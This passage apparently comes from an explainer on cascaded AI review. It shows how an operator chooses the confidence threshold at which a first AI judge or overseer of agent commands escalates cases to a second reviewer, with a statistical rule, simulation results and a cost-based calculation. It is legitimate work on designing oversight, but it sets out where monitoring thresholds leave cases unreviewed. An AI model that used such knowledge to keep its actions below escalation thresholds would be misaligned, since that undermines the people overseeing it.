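The share of cases that need a second reviewer also depends on the kind of case. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, Li and colleagues' cascade could accept all of Jev's verdicts on RewardBench, but it had to send 11% of cases to the second reviewer on a test of factual answers and 90% on JudgeBench.

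### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

Li and colleagues recommend about 100 labelled cases from the operator's own workload, judged by both the first and the second reviewer. For each candidate threshold, the operator counts how many cases the cascade would get right that the second reviewer alone gets wrong, and the reverse. The difference, divided by the number of cases, is d. The operator then picks the loosest threshold for which

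d − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across cases and n is the number of cases. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of d, so the rule demands that even a pessimist expects to lose no more than two points of accuracy.

If the cascade loses two cases out of 100 and gains none, the threshold fails because the pessimistic estimate is −0.043, even though d itself looks acceptable at −0.02. In simulations, operators who relied on d alone lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials. Using the pessimistic estimate reduced that share to about 5%, and to 0.6% with a separate threshold for each benchmark.

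This recipe suits judges that are often wrong. An overseer with a 2% error rate makes about two errors in 100 random verdicts, too few to set a threshold. The operator would need many more cases, or could add known bad commands and then correct for the sample having too many of them.

An operator who can estimate what mistakes cost can instead calculate the threshold. Suppose a review costs $5 and a wrong approval costs $1,000 on average. A perfect reviewer is worth calling whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. For a reviewer who catches half of the errors, the threshold is 1%. For one who catches 5%, as Anthropic's testers did on the commands that the overseer had allowed, it is 10%. Only 9% of the flagged verdicts in the worked example are wrong, so sending them all to that reviewer would cost more than it saves.
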